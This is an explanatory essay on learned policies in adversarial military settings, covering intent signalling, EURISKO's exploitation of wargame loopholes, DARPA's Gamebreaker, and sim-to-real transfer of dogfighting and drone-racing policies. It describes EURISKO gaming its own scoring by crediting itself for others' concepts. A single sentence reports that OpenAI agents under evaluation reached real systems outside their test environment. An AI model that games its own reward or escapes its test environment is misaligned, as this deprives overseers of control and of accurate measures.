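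Self-play in a zero-sum battle also rewards a policy for disguising its intent, because attacks that look like patrols are harder to stop, and patrols that sometimes look like attacks make real attacks harder to recognise. If training does not reach the equilibrium, some revealing habits will remain, but a rival without a copy of the policy would need many encounters to find them. Some randomness does not serve to hide anything. OpenAI Five sampled each action from a set of probabilities, so two different actions in the same situation did not necessarily reflect different plans.

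A real crisis is not zero-sum, because both sides may want a harmless patrol to look harmless. A training game that scores only wins and losses does not reward a policy for being easy to understand.

### What one manoeuvre tells an observer

In another invented example, an observer knows from experience that 20% of approaching drones are attacking and the rest are on patrol. A certain manoeuvre, say a sudden descent towards the coast, occurs in 60% of attacks and 10% of patrols. After seeing it, the observer can calculate the chance of an attack with Bayes' rule:

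P(attack | manoeuvre) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

If the rival installs a learned policy that also descends in half of its patrols, perhaps because flying low helps it avoid detection, the 0.1 becomes 0.5 and the answer drops to 0.12 / 0.52, or 23%. The manoeuvre is then almost useless as a warning, although attacks look exactly as they did before.

| Patrols that include the manoeuvre | Chance of attack if seen | Chance of attack if not seen |
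|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 23% | 17% |

Not seeing the manoeuvre is also less reassuring now. If the policy also attacks differently, descending in only 10% of attacks, a descent becomes evidence against an attack and lowers the estimated probability of one to 5%.

It would be dangerous for the observer to keep using the old figures. In 100 encounters with the policy in the second row, the observer would see the manoeuvre 52 times and expect about 31 of these to be attacks, when only 12 are. To correct the figures, the observer would need a record of encounters with the new policy, which doesn't exist at the start of a conflict. A state can use simulation to measure how often its own drones descend on patrol, but that measurement is of little use for predicting the behaviour of a rival's separately trained policy.

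### Opponent models and inferred goals

Researchers have two main ways of automating such judgements. The first, opponent modelling, predicts what another agent will do, or what type of agent it is, from its actions so far. A simple opponent model keeps a list of candidate policies and updates the probability of each after every action, using the calculation above. Other opponent models are neural networks trained on records of many opponents. Researchers usually test a model on opponents it did not train on, and measure how well it predicts them or how much more an agent wins by using it to adapt. But if the same training method produced both sets of opponents, they may share many habits, which would make the test too easy.

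A model can give a wrong estimate with high confidence when it doesn't include the policy a drone is using. Suppose it includes only the two original types, attackers that descend 60% of the time and patrols that descend 10% of the time. The real drone is on patrol with the learned policy and descends in 5 of 10 independent sightings. Because 50% is much closer to 60% than to 10%, the estimated probability of an attack rises from 20% to 97%. More sightings at the same rate would push it higher still. If the model also included patrols that descend half the time, with the two kinds of patrol assumed equally common, the same ten sightings would raise the estimate only to 29%.

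The cyclic attacker in Go predicted KataGo's moves using KataGo's own network, an almost ideal model. It used the same network to predict other Go programs, which is probably one reason it rarely beat them.

The second method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Researchers often test it on simulated agents whose reward they chose, and check whether it recovers that reward or one that leads to the same behaviour. The second check is easier to pass because many rewards can explain the same actions. A drone that circles a port for an hour might be rewarded for photographing ships or for staying within range of them, and would fly the same circles in both cases.

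An observer using this method also has to make an assumption about the agent's competence, usually that it acts nearly optimally. Under that assumption, KataGo's lost games would suggest that its reward did not penalize losing large groups of stones, when in fact KataGo had misjudged their safety. Even a perfectly recovered reward might not reveal whether a particular flight is a patrol or an attack, because developers fix the reward during training, long before anyone decides the flight's purpose.

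### Signalling in wargames

Defence researchers have instead asked how leaders would use and interpret autonomous forces. The best-known example, RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), includes a wargame of a conventional conflict. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. They changed these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

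It is unclear how well such a signal would work outside a game. The setting is in software, so a drone allowed to fire on its own can look identical to one that must ask permission. The rival would have to be told which setting was in use, and would have to believe it. Even then, the rival could not tell what the drone's policy would do just from knowing that it was acting autonomously.

RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human deterrence signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. The researchers list this as an implication, separately from what happened in the game. It is plausible for policies trained by self-play. A pilot who turns away to de-escalate relies on the other side to recognise the gesture, but a policy that has only played to win may have learned that an opponent turning away is a good target. The researchers describe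 their work as exploratory, and one wargame can show how a misunderstanding might happen but not how often.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes more recent crisis simulations, run in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the games varied what they knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. Random assignment can isolate the effect of that knowledge, which a single game cannot. But a player could know exactly how much AI a rival uses and still not know what a particular descent towards the coast means. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop exercise about the South China Sea in which both superpowers had large uncrewed forces, and notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive. Keeping a person in charge therefore does not guarantee a good view of the other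 side's behaviour.

An observer of a swarm also has to decide whether to watch individual drones or the whole swarm. Daniel Trusilo argues in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022) that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable at achieving its objective. He adds that this unpredictability makes a swarm harder to defend against, which gives armed forces a reason to keep the drones unpredictable.

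A state that wanted others to understand its patrols could add a fixed rule forbidding the descent except in an attack. If only 1% of patrols broke the rule by accident, a descent would mean a 94% chance of attack. But its rivals would have to trust that every drone followed the rule, and the state would have a strong incentive to leave the descent out of its next surprise attack.

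## Can AI find game-breaking strategies in military wargames?

An armed force that wants a program to discover new tactics must give it simulated battles to practise in, and wargames are an obvious choice. Programs have helped people find winning strategies in commercial wargames since at least 1981. It is much harder to tell whether such a strategy would work in a war or only exploits the game's rules.

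### EURISKO's space fleets

In Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used his program EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament in 1981. It won, and a very different fleet won the next year. Lenat writes in *EURISKO*, his account published in 1983, that nobody connected with the program had played or watched the game before the first tournament.

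Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, such as armour, speed and weapons, and fleet design usually decided the battle. The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, and most players entered similar fleets. Lenat started EURISKO with a fleet of this kind.

EURISKO made random changes to its fleets, simulated battles between them, and looked for differences that might explain who won. It turned these differences into design rules, such as "more armour is better", which guided later changes. When three fleets beat one another in a loop, EURISKO kept all three at a lower score and tried something very different.

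The 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15 of its original 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

EURISKO had also found a lifeboat that survived round after round because nothing could hit it. With such a ship in the fleet, a losing player could withdraw everything else for repairs and then start the battle again. EURISKO designed another ship to destroy lifeboats, in case an opponent used the same strategy, but none did. Lenat explained the repair trick to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

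Several of these advantages came from gaps in the rules. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft preserved in Lenat's files, Housman (1982) complains that missiles weighed nothing and launchers never ran out of them. Housman also calls the repairs unrealistically fast and objects to players buying single weapons just to absorb damage. Most of Lenat's ships carried a laser for this purpose. Another rule reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit cut the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

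Lenat calls the discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" with little application to real naval design. If the game is meant to represent a space battle, they are simulator exploits. The preference for many cheap ships may be sounder, because an enormous gun that sinks one ship per shot is wasted on small ships. But how far a fleet should go in that direction depended on rules such as free missiles.

For 1982 the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless, and changed other rules. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the final version of the rules came out only a week or so before the tournament (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but some of EURISKO's general rules of thumb still helped, such as choosing a value close to the extreme but not at it. Most ships in the new fleet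 were very fast and had no armour. According to Lenat, the organisers then said that they would end the tournaments if he won again.

### How much did EURISKO contribute?

Lenat read EURISKO's results every morning, deleted design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

EURISKO needed this supervision partly because it could exploit its own scoring system. In one run, a rule's score kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. Johnson explains that the rule searched for the highest-scoring new concepts and listed itself as their creator.

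Some people doubt that the wins show much about EURISKO. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum discussion, suggests that almost any program able to simulate many battles might have found a winning fleet. The 1981 runner-up's fleet, which was similar but less extreme, gives this some support. The discussion proposes testing the idea with standard methods but reports no attempt. A test with the original program may now be possible. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in a public archive in 2023 and says that another user has since run it, but does not report that anyone has reproduced the winning fleets.

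The size of the 1981 victory is also unclear. Lenat says it made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargaming blog, says there were three national tournaments that year with no play-off, and that conventional fleets won the other two. But Housman writes that "Rocks", ships built from hollowed-out asteroids like most of Lenat's, had won "tournaments", in the plural. According to a popular story, EURISKO sank its own damaged ships in 1982 to keep the fleet fast. Lenat's 1983 account doesn't mention this, although Housman's draft proposed letting players abandon damaged ships.

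### Gamebreaker

In May 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to automate the search for unfair advantages in games. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams that had each chosen two games. Five chose StarCraft II. Other choices included simulated football, a car-racing game, an Air Force wargame and Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulation of air and naval warfare. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, hoped to apply the algorithms later to the Defense Department's own wargames.

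DARPA called a game balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time, and unbalanced if something built into the game lets one of them win much more often. Game companies aim for balance because it makes games more enjoyable, while armed forces want imbalance in their own favour.

This definition would not have identified the problem with Trillion Credit Squadron. Both players had the same budget and rules, so equally skilled players should each have won half their games, even though some fleets beat nearly all the others. *Gamebreaker*, DARPA's call for proposals, acknowledges that a symmetrical game is easy to recognise as balanced, so it also asked teams to measure how much each weapon and tactic changed a side's chance of winning. That measurement still depends on the opponent. A new missile might raise Blue's win rate from 50% to 70% against a Red that has never faced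 it, but only to 55% once Red has learned to respond.

Each team could receive up to $1 million over 18 months. In the second half, the teams had to predict how changes chosen by the government, such as a new weapon or rule, would affect the game's balance. This made it harder to succeed with a method tailored to one set of conditions. The teams also had to apply their method to the second game, which tested whether the method was general, but not whether a tactic from the first game would work elsewhere, since a StarCraft trick has no equivalent in football.

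DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its public summary gives no results. The best-described project is Northrop Grumman's, which used the wargame Command. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* reports that the company intended to train an agent against other programs and look for new ways of combining capabilities, such as a ship's missiles with a helicopter's sensors. The game uses public data on real equipment, which the company could replace with more accurate figures. When no sonar can reach a submarine, the game shows only its last known position. The article describes the company's plans but doesn't report any strategy that the agent had found.

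### Reinforcement learning in larger wargames

A game like Command is difficult for reinforcement learning because of its size. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a player of an earlier edition may control up to about 1,000 units and make around 100,000 decisions in a game. Developers can reduce the number of decisions by writing scripts for standard actions, such as patrolling with active sonar, and having the agent learn only when to use each one. This can speed up learning by orders of magnitude, but it also limits what the agent can discover. The agent can combine the scripts in new ways but cannot invent a new kind of patrol. This limit may also prevent some exploits.

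Cost was another obstacle in 2020, when Goodman and colleagues estimated that AlphaStar's results had cost several million dollars, including the development team. Training has since become much cheaper for some simpler war games, such as Stratego and Generals.io. But neither game represents real equipment, so a winning strategy can't depend on an error in how a radar or a missile is represented, as it might in a naval simulator.

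Such an error could influence what an armed force buys. Goodman and colleagues describe procurement wargames, which repeat a tightly controlled scenario many times to compare a few types of equipment. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the simulator that only one of two competing missiles can exploit. That missile will win more games, and the armed force may choose it for an advantage it doesn't have. (The next section covers air-combat agents and tests on physical machines.)

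### How to judge a discovered strategy

Testers can examine a surprising strategy in four steps, from changing the simulator to testing the strategy against an opponent that adapts. In another invented example, two warships, Blue and Red, fight in a simulator. Red's radar detects everything within 40 kilometres and nothing beyond. Blue's missiles have a range of 46 kilometres but are more accurate at shorter range. After training, Blue stays 41 kilometres away and fires from there. Red never detects it, and Blue wins 90% of its games.

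The testers first replay the strategy under changed parameters. When they extend the radar's range to 45 kilometres, Blue still stops at 41, where Red can now detect it, and wins only 20% of the time. This drop alone doesn't show that the strategy is an exploit, because any strategy of staying out of an enemy's range depends on knowing that range. If the testers retrain Blue, it moves to just beyond 45 kilometres and wins 80% of its games, so the strategy works for more than one radar range.

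But every version so far has had a sharp cutoff. A real radar's chance of detecting a ship decreases gradually with distance, and the testers can approximate this with a simple formula:

p(r) = 1 / (1 + e^((r − 40)/2))

Here p(r) is the chance that one radar sweep detects a ship r kilometres away. If the sweeps are independent, the chance that at least one of ten detects it is 1 − (1 − p(r))¹⁰.

| Distance | Sharp cutoff | Gradual, one sweep | Gradual, ten sweeps |
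|---|---|---|---|
| 39 km | 100% | 62% | Nearly 100% |
| 41 km | 0% | 38% | 99% |
| 46 km | 0% | 5% | 38% |

Blue's original position, one kilometre past the sharp cutoff, was safe under that model, but with the gradual model Red has a 99% chance of detecting Blue there within ten sweeps. (The true chance may be lower, because a ship that one sweep misses in heavy rain will probably escape the next one too.) After retraining with the gradual model, Blue fires from close to its maximum range and wins 60% of its games. Firing from beyond an enemy's reach is a sound and very old idea, but the discovery was partly a simulator exploit, because Blue's original position was safe only with the sharp cutoff.

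Next, the testers run the strategy in a second simulator, preferably one from a different team. If it fails there, they can compare the two simulators to find out why. If it succeeds, they still need to check how the second simulator models radar, because both teams may have treated the same published range as a sharp cutoff.

The third step is to ask experts to name the physical assumption the strategy depends on. Here, the assumption is that Red's radar receives no detectable echo from a ship at 41 kilometres. A radar engineer would immediately reject this, because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance. At 41 kilometres the echo is still (40/41)⁴, or 91%, as strong as at 40, and a 9% drop can't turn certain detection into none.

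The experts' explanation also needs a test, because a plausible one can be wrong. In EURISKO's games, ships with energy guns kept losing, and the program inferred that a weapon unable to hit at long range was probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat considered this a good rule, but energy guns failed mainly because heavy armour stopped them. In the warship example, the testers could let Red see Blue at any distance. If Blue still won 90% of its games from 41 kilometres, the radar's cutoff would not be the reason for its success.

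Experts may also notice tactics that are missing. Lenat (1983) points out in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that a program experimenting in a simulator with Newtonian physics could never discover relativity. Similarly, a real ship can weaken its radar echo by turning its bow towards the enemy, but Blue has no reason to learn this if the simulator's radar model uses only distance. The first two steps would not reveal the omission if both simulators shared it.

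Finally, the testers let Red adapt by freezing Blue and retraining Red, as in the exploitability tests described earlier. They then retrain Blue against the new Red. Red might learn to charge in the direction the missiles came from, or to send a helicopter to look beyond its radar's range. If Blue's win rate falls from 60% to 45% and retraining doesn't restore it, the strategy's advantage was temporary. The testers should correct the radar before this step, or Red may learn to defend against an attack that is impossible outside the simulator, like the hiders that locked every box to stop seekers from surfing.

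EURISKO's 1981 fleet never faced this last test. The tournament was single elimination, so each opponent met the fleet only once, and the organisers changed the rules before the next tournament. Lenat's opponent in the final already had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, so the main fleet might have had little advantage over his. He surrendered because of the threat of endless repairs. Housman expected asteroid ships and missiles to become even more dominant under the old rules, and some games had already lasted more than 400 turns without a winner.

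## Do strategies and exploits learned in simulation work in the physical world?

A strategy may pass every simulated test in the previous section and still fail on a real ship or aircraft, because two simulators can share a mistake. Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and using it in the physical world. A strategy transfers when the features of the simulator it relies on also exist in the physical world. The three evader drones from the first section rely on different features, so their strategies would not transfer equally well.

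The drone that dives at walls relies on a flaw in the simulator's collision checks, so it would crash in the physical world. Box surfing in hide-and-seek would fail there for a similar reason.

The hovering drone's trick exploits a weakness in the pursuer's policy. The policy is software, so its owner can copy it unchanged from the simulator to a real drone, which would then have the same weakness. The trick should still work if the real pursuer's sensors give its network much the same information as the simulator did, but they may not. The simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay down received the exact positions of the opponent's joints, which a physical robot would have to estimate from camera images. Errors in those estimates might stop the attack from working, or they might make the runner fall more often.

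The climbing drone's strategy depends on trading height for speed, which any decent simulator models correctly. It also depends on the drone's climb rate and battery life, which a simulator could easily get wrong. Even a sound strategy can fail if the policy carries it out badly. For example, if real motors respond more slowly than simulated ones, the drone may overshoot every turn. A failed flight therefore doesn't prove that the strategy exploited an error in the simulator.

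A program that acts only on other computers does not need its strategies to work in the physical world, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their test environment.

### Three ways to narrow the gap

An invented example shows what engineers can do about the differences. A drone dives straight down at 15 metres a second and has to stop before it hits the ground. If its rotors can produce k times its weight in thrust, the distance it needs is

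s = v² / (2(k − 1)g)

where v is its speed and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. In the simulator k is 3, so the drone needs 5.7 metres, and the policy learns to start braking at 6. The real drone has a partly drained battery and k is only 2.7. It needs 6.7 metres, so it crashes.

One remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real machine and putting the results into the simulator. If the real machine brakes more weakly than the simulated one, a policy trained in the corrected simulator would learn to brake earlier. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) used a drone model identified from real flight data, but its policies were still sensitive to errors in mass, inertia and motor limits. System identification removes errors only in the quantities that engineers measured, on the machine they measured,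 so errors return with a different drone or a weaker battery.

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties during training so that a policy cannot depend on any one setting. Suppose k varies between 2.5 and 3.5 from one practice flight to the next, and the policy can't detect its value. To be safe in the worst case, it must start braking at 7.6 metres, nearly two metres earlier than a drone with a k of 3 needs to, so it sacrifices some performance for safety. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, relied on this method for their racing drones and avoided extensive system identification.

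Randomisation also removes simulator exploits that depend on one exact number. The warship in the previous section stayed one kilometre beyond a radar's sharp cutoff, which would have been a poor choice if the cutoff had moved from game to game. But varying the numbers doesn't help when the equations are wrong. Different box weights and floor friction would probably not have stopped the seekers from surfing, because the simulator pushed them along whether or not they touched the floor.

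The remaining remedy is to use data from real flights, which can reveal effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, a rotor that descends into its own downwash loses thrust. If the simulator omits this, so does every randomised version of it, and engineers who haven't thought of the effect won't measure it. If real flights reveal it, engineers can correct the simulator or continue training the policy on the recordings. Such data are scarce, because a real drone can't fly faster than real time and may break when it crashes. They also cover only situations in which somebody has flown, and these seldom include a fight with the enemy's latest drone.

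None of these methods removes an exploit that relies on the opponent's behaviour if the opponent's policy stays the same throughout training. A pursuer can train with a hundred different battery levels and still never encounter an evader that hovers.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

American researchers have transferred air combat policies learned in a simulator to a full-size fighter. The work began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020 to test whether programs could learn to dogfight, or fight at close range. Eight teams took part, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulated arena and the practice opponents (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*).

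Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), whose team from Lockheed Martin came second, set out the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Two simulated F-16s fight for up to 300 seconds, and each agent works the controls 50 times a second. The guns fire no bullets. Instead, an aircraft takes damage whenever it is inside a cone, two degrees wide, that extends from its opponent's nose. The damage per second depends on the distance d in feet:

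D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for 500 ≤ d ≤ 3000

At any other distance it is zero. An aircraft loses when its health runs out or when it drops below 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). If time runs out first, the fight is a draw.

The agents received the exact position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft. This was a considerable advantage because the cone is only about 35 feet across at a range of 1,000 feet, so an agent that misjudged its opponent's position by 20 feet sideways would miss even if it flew perfectly. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials.

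APL trained the best of its practice opponents by self-play against older versions, with stronger versions appearing more often. Lockheed's agent practised against itself and 30 other opponents, which were scripted agents, earlier versions of itself or imitations of rival teams' agents. It played harder opponents more often, but each opponent got at least 0.2% and at most 11.7% of the games. AlphaStar's main agents were matched with opponents in a similar way.

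Lockheed's agent consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. The designers rewarded one of the three for getting behind its opponent, as fighter pilots learn to do. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and those two learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. So Lockheed's choice of reward contributed a lot to its agent's head-on attacks.

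Heron Systems, a company outside the traditional defence industry, beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final in August 2020. Its agent then beat Banger, a human F-16 pilot and graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, 5–0. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success largely to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described the agents as "playing chicken". Banger flew much as F-16 pilots learn to, and the agent usually shot him down as the two aircraft first met. In the last fight he survived these early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the agent's plane of motion, but he still lost.

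### What kind of strategy was the head-on attack?

Heron's attack relied partly on the simulator, which gave the agent perfect information and counted accurate aim as a hit. It may also have exploited the habits of human pilots. Aircraft that fly at each other can easily collide, and The Washington Times (2024) reports that the AI in the simulator had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. A pilot who has practised under such rules for years may be slow to expect an opponent to ignore them.

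The attack also makes some sense, because an aircraft that can aim accurately enough during a very short pass doesn't need to spend a minute getting behind its opponent. An uncrewed aircraft might have less reason to avoid a collision in war, so the attack could be more useful there than in a test flight with people on board. Flight tests under safety rules therefore can't properly establish how well it works.

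Pope and colleagues also found that moving an agent from one computer to another could change who won. Identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor, by about one part in a million. The differences built up over thousands of control steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so they trained their policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and outputs cut to two, which made the results more consistent. A gust of wind or a slow actuator would disturb a real aircraft far more than these rounding differences, and could also change who wins a dogfight.

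### From the simulator to the X-62A

The next stage was DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. DARPA had originally planned to fly the agents on small uncrewed aircraft first, but went straight to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager said there were no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation, without specifying what they were.

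Between then and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights and its developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That September it flew against a crewed F-16, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* gives the closest distance as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles an hour, which is presumably the closing speed. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

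The most detailed public account of what had to change is *Autonomy for the World*, from Shield AI, one of the developers. In it, an engineer describes training agents in a league of increasingly capable opponents, with millions of simulated dogfights a day. The agents then ran on the aircraft's actual hardware, connected to a simulation, before they flew. To qualify, an agent had to fly smoothly and was expected to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it started with an advantage and be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it started at a disadvantage.

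The limits were much stricter than in AlphaDogfight. The X-62A had to stay above 10,000 feet, ten times the height of the simulated floor, and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The separation limit removed much of the reward for a head-on attack. Under the AlphaDogfight formula, an agent that closes at a steady speed and holds its aim from 3,000 feet down to 500 inflicts 36% of its damage inside 1,000 feet and 84% inside 2,000 feet. The closest distance reported for the nose-to-nose passes was 2,000 feet. The flights therefore tested whether the agents could fly such a pass safely, but not at the distances where a Heron-style attack would do most of its damage.

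Early in the flights, the test pilots found that Shield AI's agent approached too aggressively when it was about to shoot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and the engineers added this limit to the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety both improved immediately, but gives no figures for either. The better precision suggests that the simulator had made fast approaches look more accurate than they were. The pilots may also have suggested the limit because they disliked being in the aircraft during these approaches.

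It is hard to judge from public information how much of the agents' skill carried over to real flight. The Washington Times notes that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won the dogfights. We know the number of flights, the closest pass and the amount of rewritten software, but not how often a tactic that worked in simulation failed in the air. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. In a test flight, both crews have agreed on the rules and want everyone to land safely.

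### A filter between the policy and the aircraft

Engineers can also limit a learned policy's actions without changing the policy. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a safety filter that sits between the policy and the controls. The filter predicts where the aircraft would go if it switched to a simple backup manoeuvre. As the aircraft nears the point where the backup could no longer keep it safe, the filter starts to override the policy's commands. The researchers tested the filter with a learned controller in an X-62A simulation that they had built from flight-test data.

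A similar filter flew on the real aircraft in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 of its tests, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits. But a human was flying, so these results don't show how the filter would work with a learned dogfighting policy in the air.

A filter of this kind could stop a drone from diving into the ground even if its policy had learned to treat the ground as harmless. But if the policy had trained without the filter, the filter would override some of its commands during a fight. An opponent who knew the limits it enforces could also try to lure the drone towards them. Training the policy with the filter on should help it cope with the overrides, but wouldn't necessarily protect it from being lured.

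### Gripen and missile evasion

The X-62A's published dogfights took place at close range. In 2025, the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur at distances beyond a pilot's sight, where a fight depends on radar, missiles and when to turn away. GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Centaur learned by reinforcement learning. It controlled a Gripen E, a production fighter, on three flights between 28 May and 3 June.

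TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human pilot on the third flight. Centaur flew its own aircraft and told the pilot aboard when to fire, according to Saab's press release in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025). GovCon Exec adds that the tests included changes to the mission and missing data, which makes them more demanding than AlphaDogfight, where the agents had perfect information. In their announcements, the companies call the flights a success but don't say how often either side would have won.

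Exercises against crewed aircraft use simulated missile shots, so someone has to calculate whether each shot would have hit. The flights could show that Centaur's manoeuvres are possible in a real Gripen. But if its tactics depended on a model that overestimated its missiles, the flights would not reveal this unless the exercise used a more accurate model.

In February 2026 Lockheed announced that its own agent had flown the X-62A in a missile-evasion project with the Air Force's Test Pilot School. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the agent trained on billions of simulated missions and that the flights covered more than 100 test points. Engineers fed flight data back into training by adjusting the simulator to match the aircraft's real behaviour, and they sent updated software to the aircraft within hours. Lockheed also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in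 flight matches its behaviour in simulation. These might warn of a mismatch before it causes an accident.

Lockheed says the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The published account contains no evasion rate and no comparison with the simulated results, so outsiders can't check the claim. Even an agent that reproduced its simulated manoeuvres exactly could be hit if the real missile turned more tightly than the simulated one.

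### Drone races

Small drones are cheap enough for researchers to crash, and the published results are much more detailed. In 2023 a program called Swift flew real racing drones at the level of human champions. Pasumarti and colleagues describe it as one of several racing programs that were rewarded for progress towards the next gate and trained as if each drone were racing alone. Such training does little to teach a program to block or overtake.

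Pasumarti and colleagues instead trained two drones against each other in simulation. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for violent turns. It earned nothing directly for speed, blocking or overtaking. For comparison, the team trained a drone alone, rewarding it for progress.

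In simulated races without obstacles, the competitive policy beat the solo one in all 50 races on a figure-of-eight track and in 42 of 50 on a more complicated track. With obstacles, the solo policy never completed a three-lap run. It had to fly away from the next gate to get round an obstacle, and the progress reward penalized this.

The team then flew both policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. The competitive policy crashed less often than the solo policy, and its average speed was closer to its speed in simulation, differing by 0.43 metres a second compared with 0.76. Both policies used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the opponent acted as further randomisation by pushing the learner into situations it would not have met alone, but they did not test this.

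At least two competitive behaviours carried over from simulation to real drones. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the drone behind it into the frame. Blocking relies on two drones being unable to occupy the same space, which is true in both simulation and the physical world. The policy also flew a safer line when its opponent had already crashed. In a comparison on the more complicated track, its average speed dropped from 5.9 to 5.3 metres a second once it had no rival.

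The competitive policy coped less well with an unfamiliar opponent. The team had trained another policy with rewards for both progress and overtaking, which transferred badly and lost to its other opponents. But it drew all three of its real races against the competitive policy, which crashed twice while clearly ahead and once when both drones rushed for the same gate at the start. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the weaker drone behaved in ways the stronger one had not seen in training. The Go attackers beat much stronger players after training to do so, whereas this drone was just flying badly.

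With only three races per pairing, the win rates are very uncertain. Each drone also received its opponent's exact position from cameras around the hall, so the results don't show whether the policies would work with the drones' own sensors.

### Pursuit and evasion

Gavin and colleagues trained a pursuer with a net to catch an evader, much like the invented chase in the first section. The pursuer lost points for leaving the arena, so it kept away from the walls, and at first the evader could learn to stay near them. The team then added a penalty zone along the walls for the evader only. Staying near the walls would work in a real indoor arena of the same size, but a drone in the open air has no walls to stay near.

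After about an hour and a half of training on one graphics processor, the evader had learned to dive, stop suddenly and feint. The pursuer had learned to bank at more than 45 degrees to catch it and to use both sides of its net. The team then flew the pursuer as a real drone against a simulated evader, in an arena measuring 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The drone made seven catches in 28 seconds without crashing. That is one catch every 4 seconds, close to the simulation average of 3.8 seconds, with each failure counted as 10 seconds.

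Over each hundredth of a second, the real drone's horizontal position typically differed from the simulator's prediction by about 9 millimetres. These errors needn't build up, because the cameras gave the policy the drone's true position again before nearly every command. The test is good evidence that the pursuer's flying transferred, but weaker evidence about the contest as a whole, because the evader was simulated. It had no motors that could respond late and no body for the pursuer's downwash to disturb.

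The evader's simulated tricks are also a poor guide to how the pursuer would handle other opponents. Gavin and colleagues compared the pursuer with two older methods, flying straight at the target and following an improved missile guidance rule. They also tried two simpler evaders, one that hovers and one that uses a formula to move away from the pursuer and the walls. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulated chases that ended in a catch within ten seconds, in an arena 40 metres wide.

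| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Formula-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flies straight at target** | 100% | 16% | 25% |
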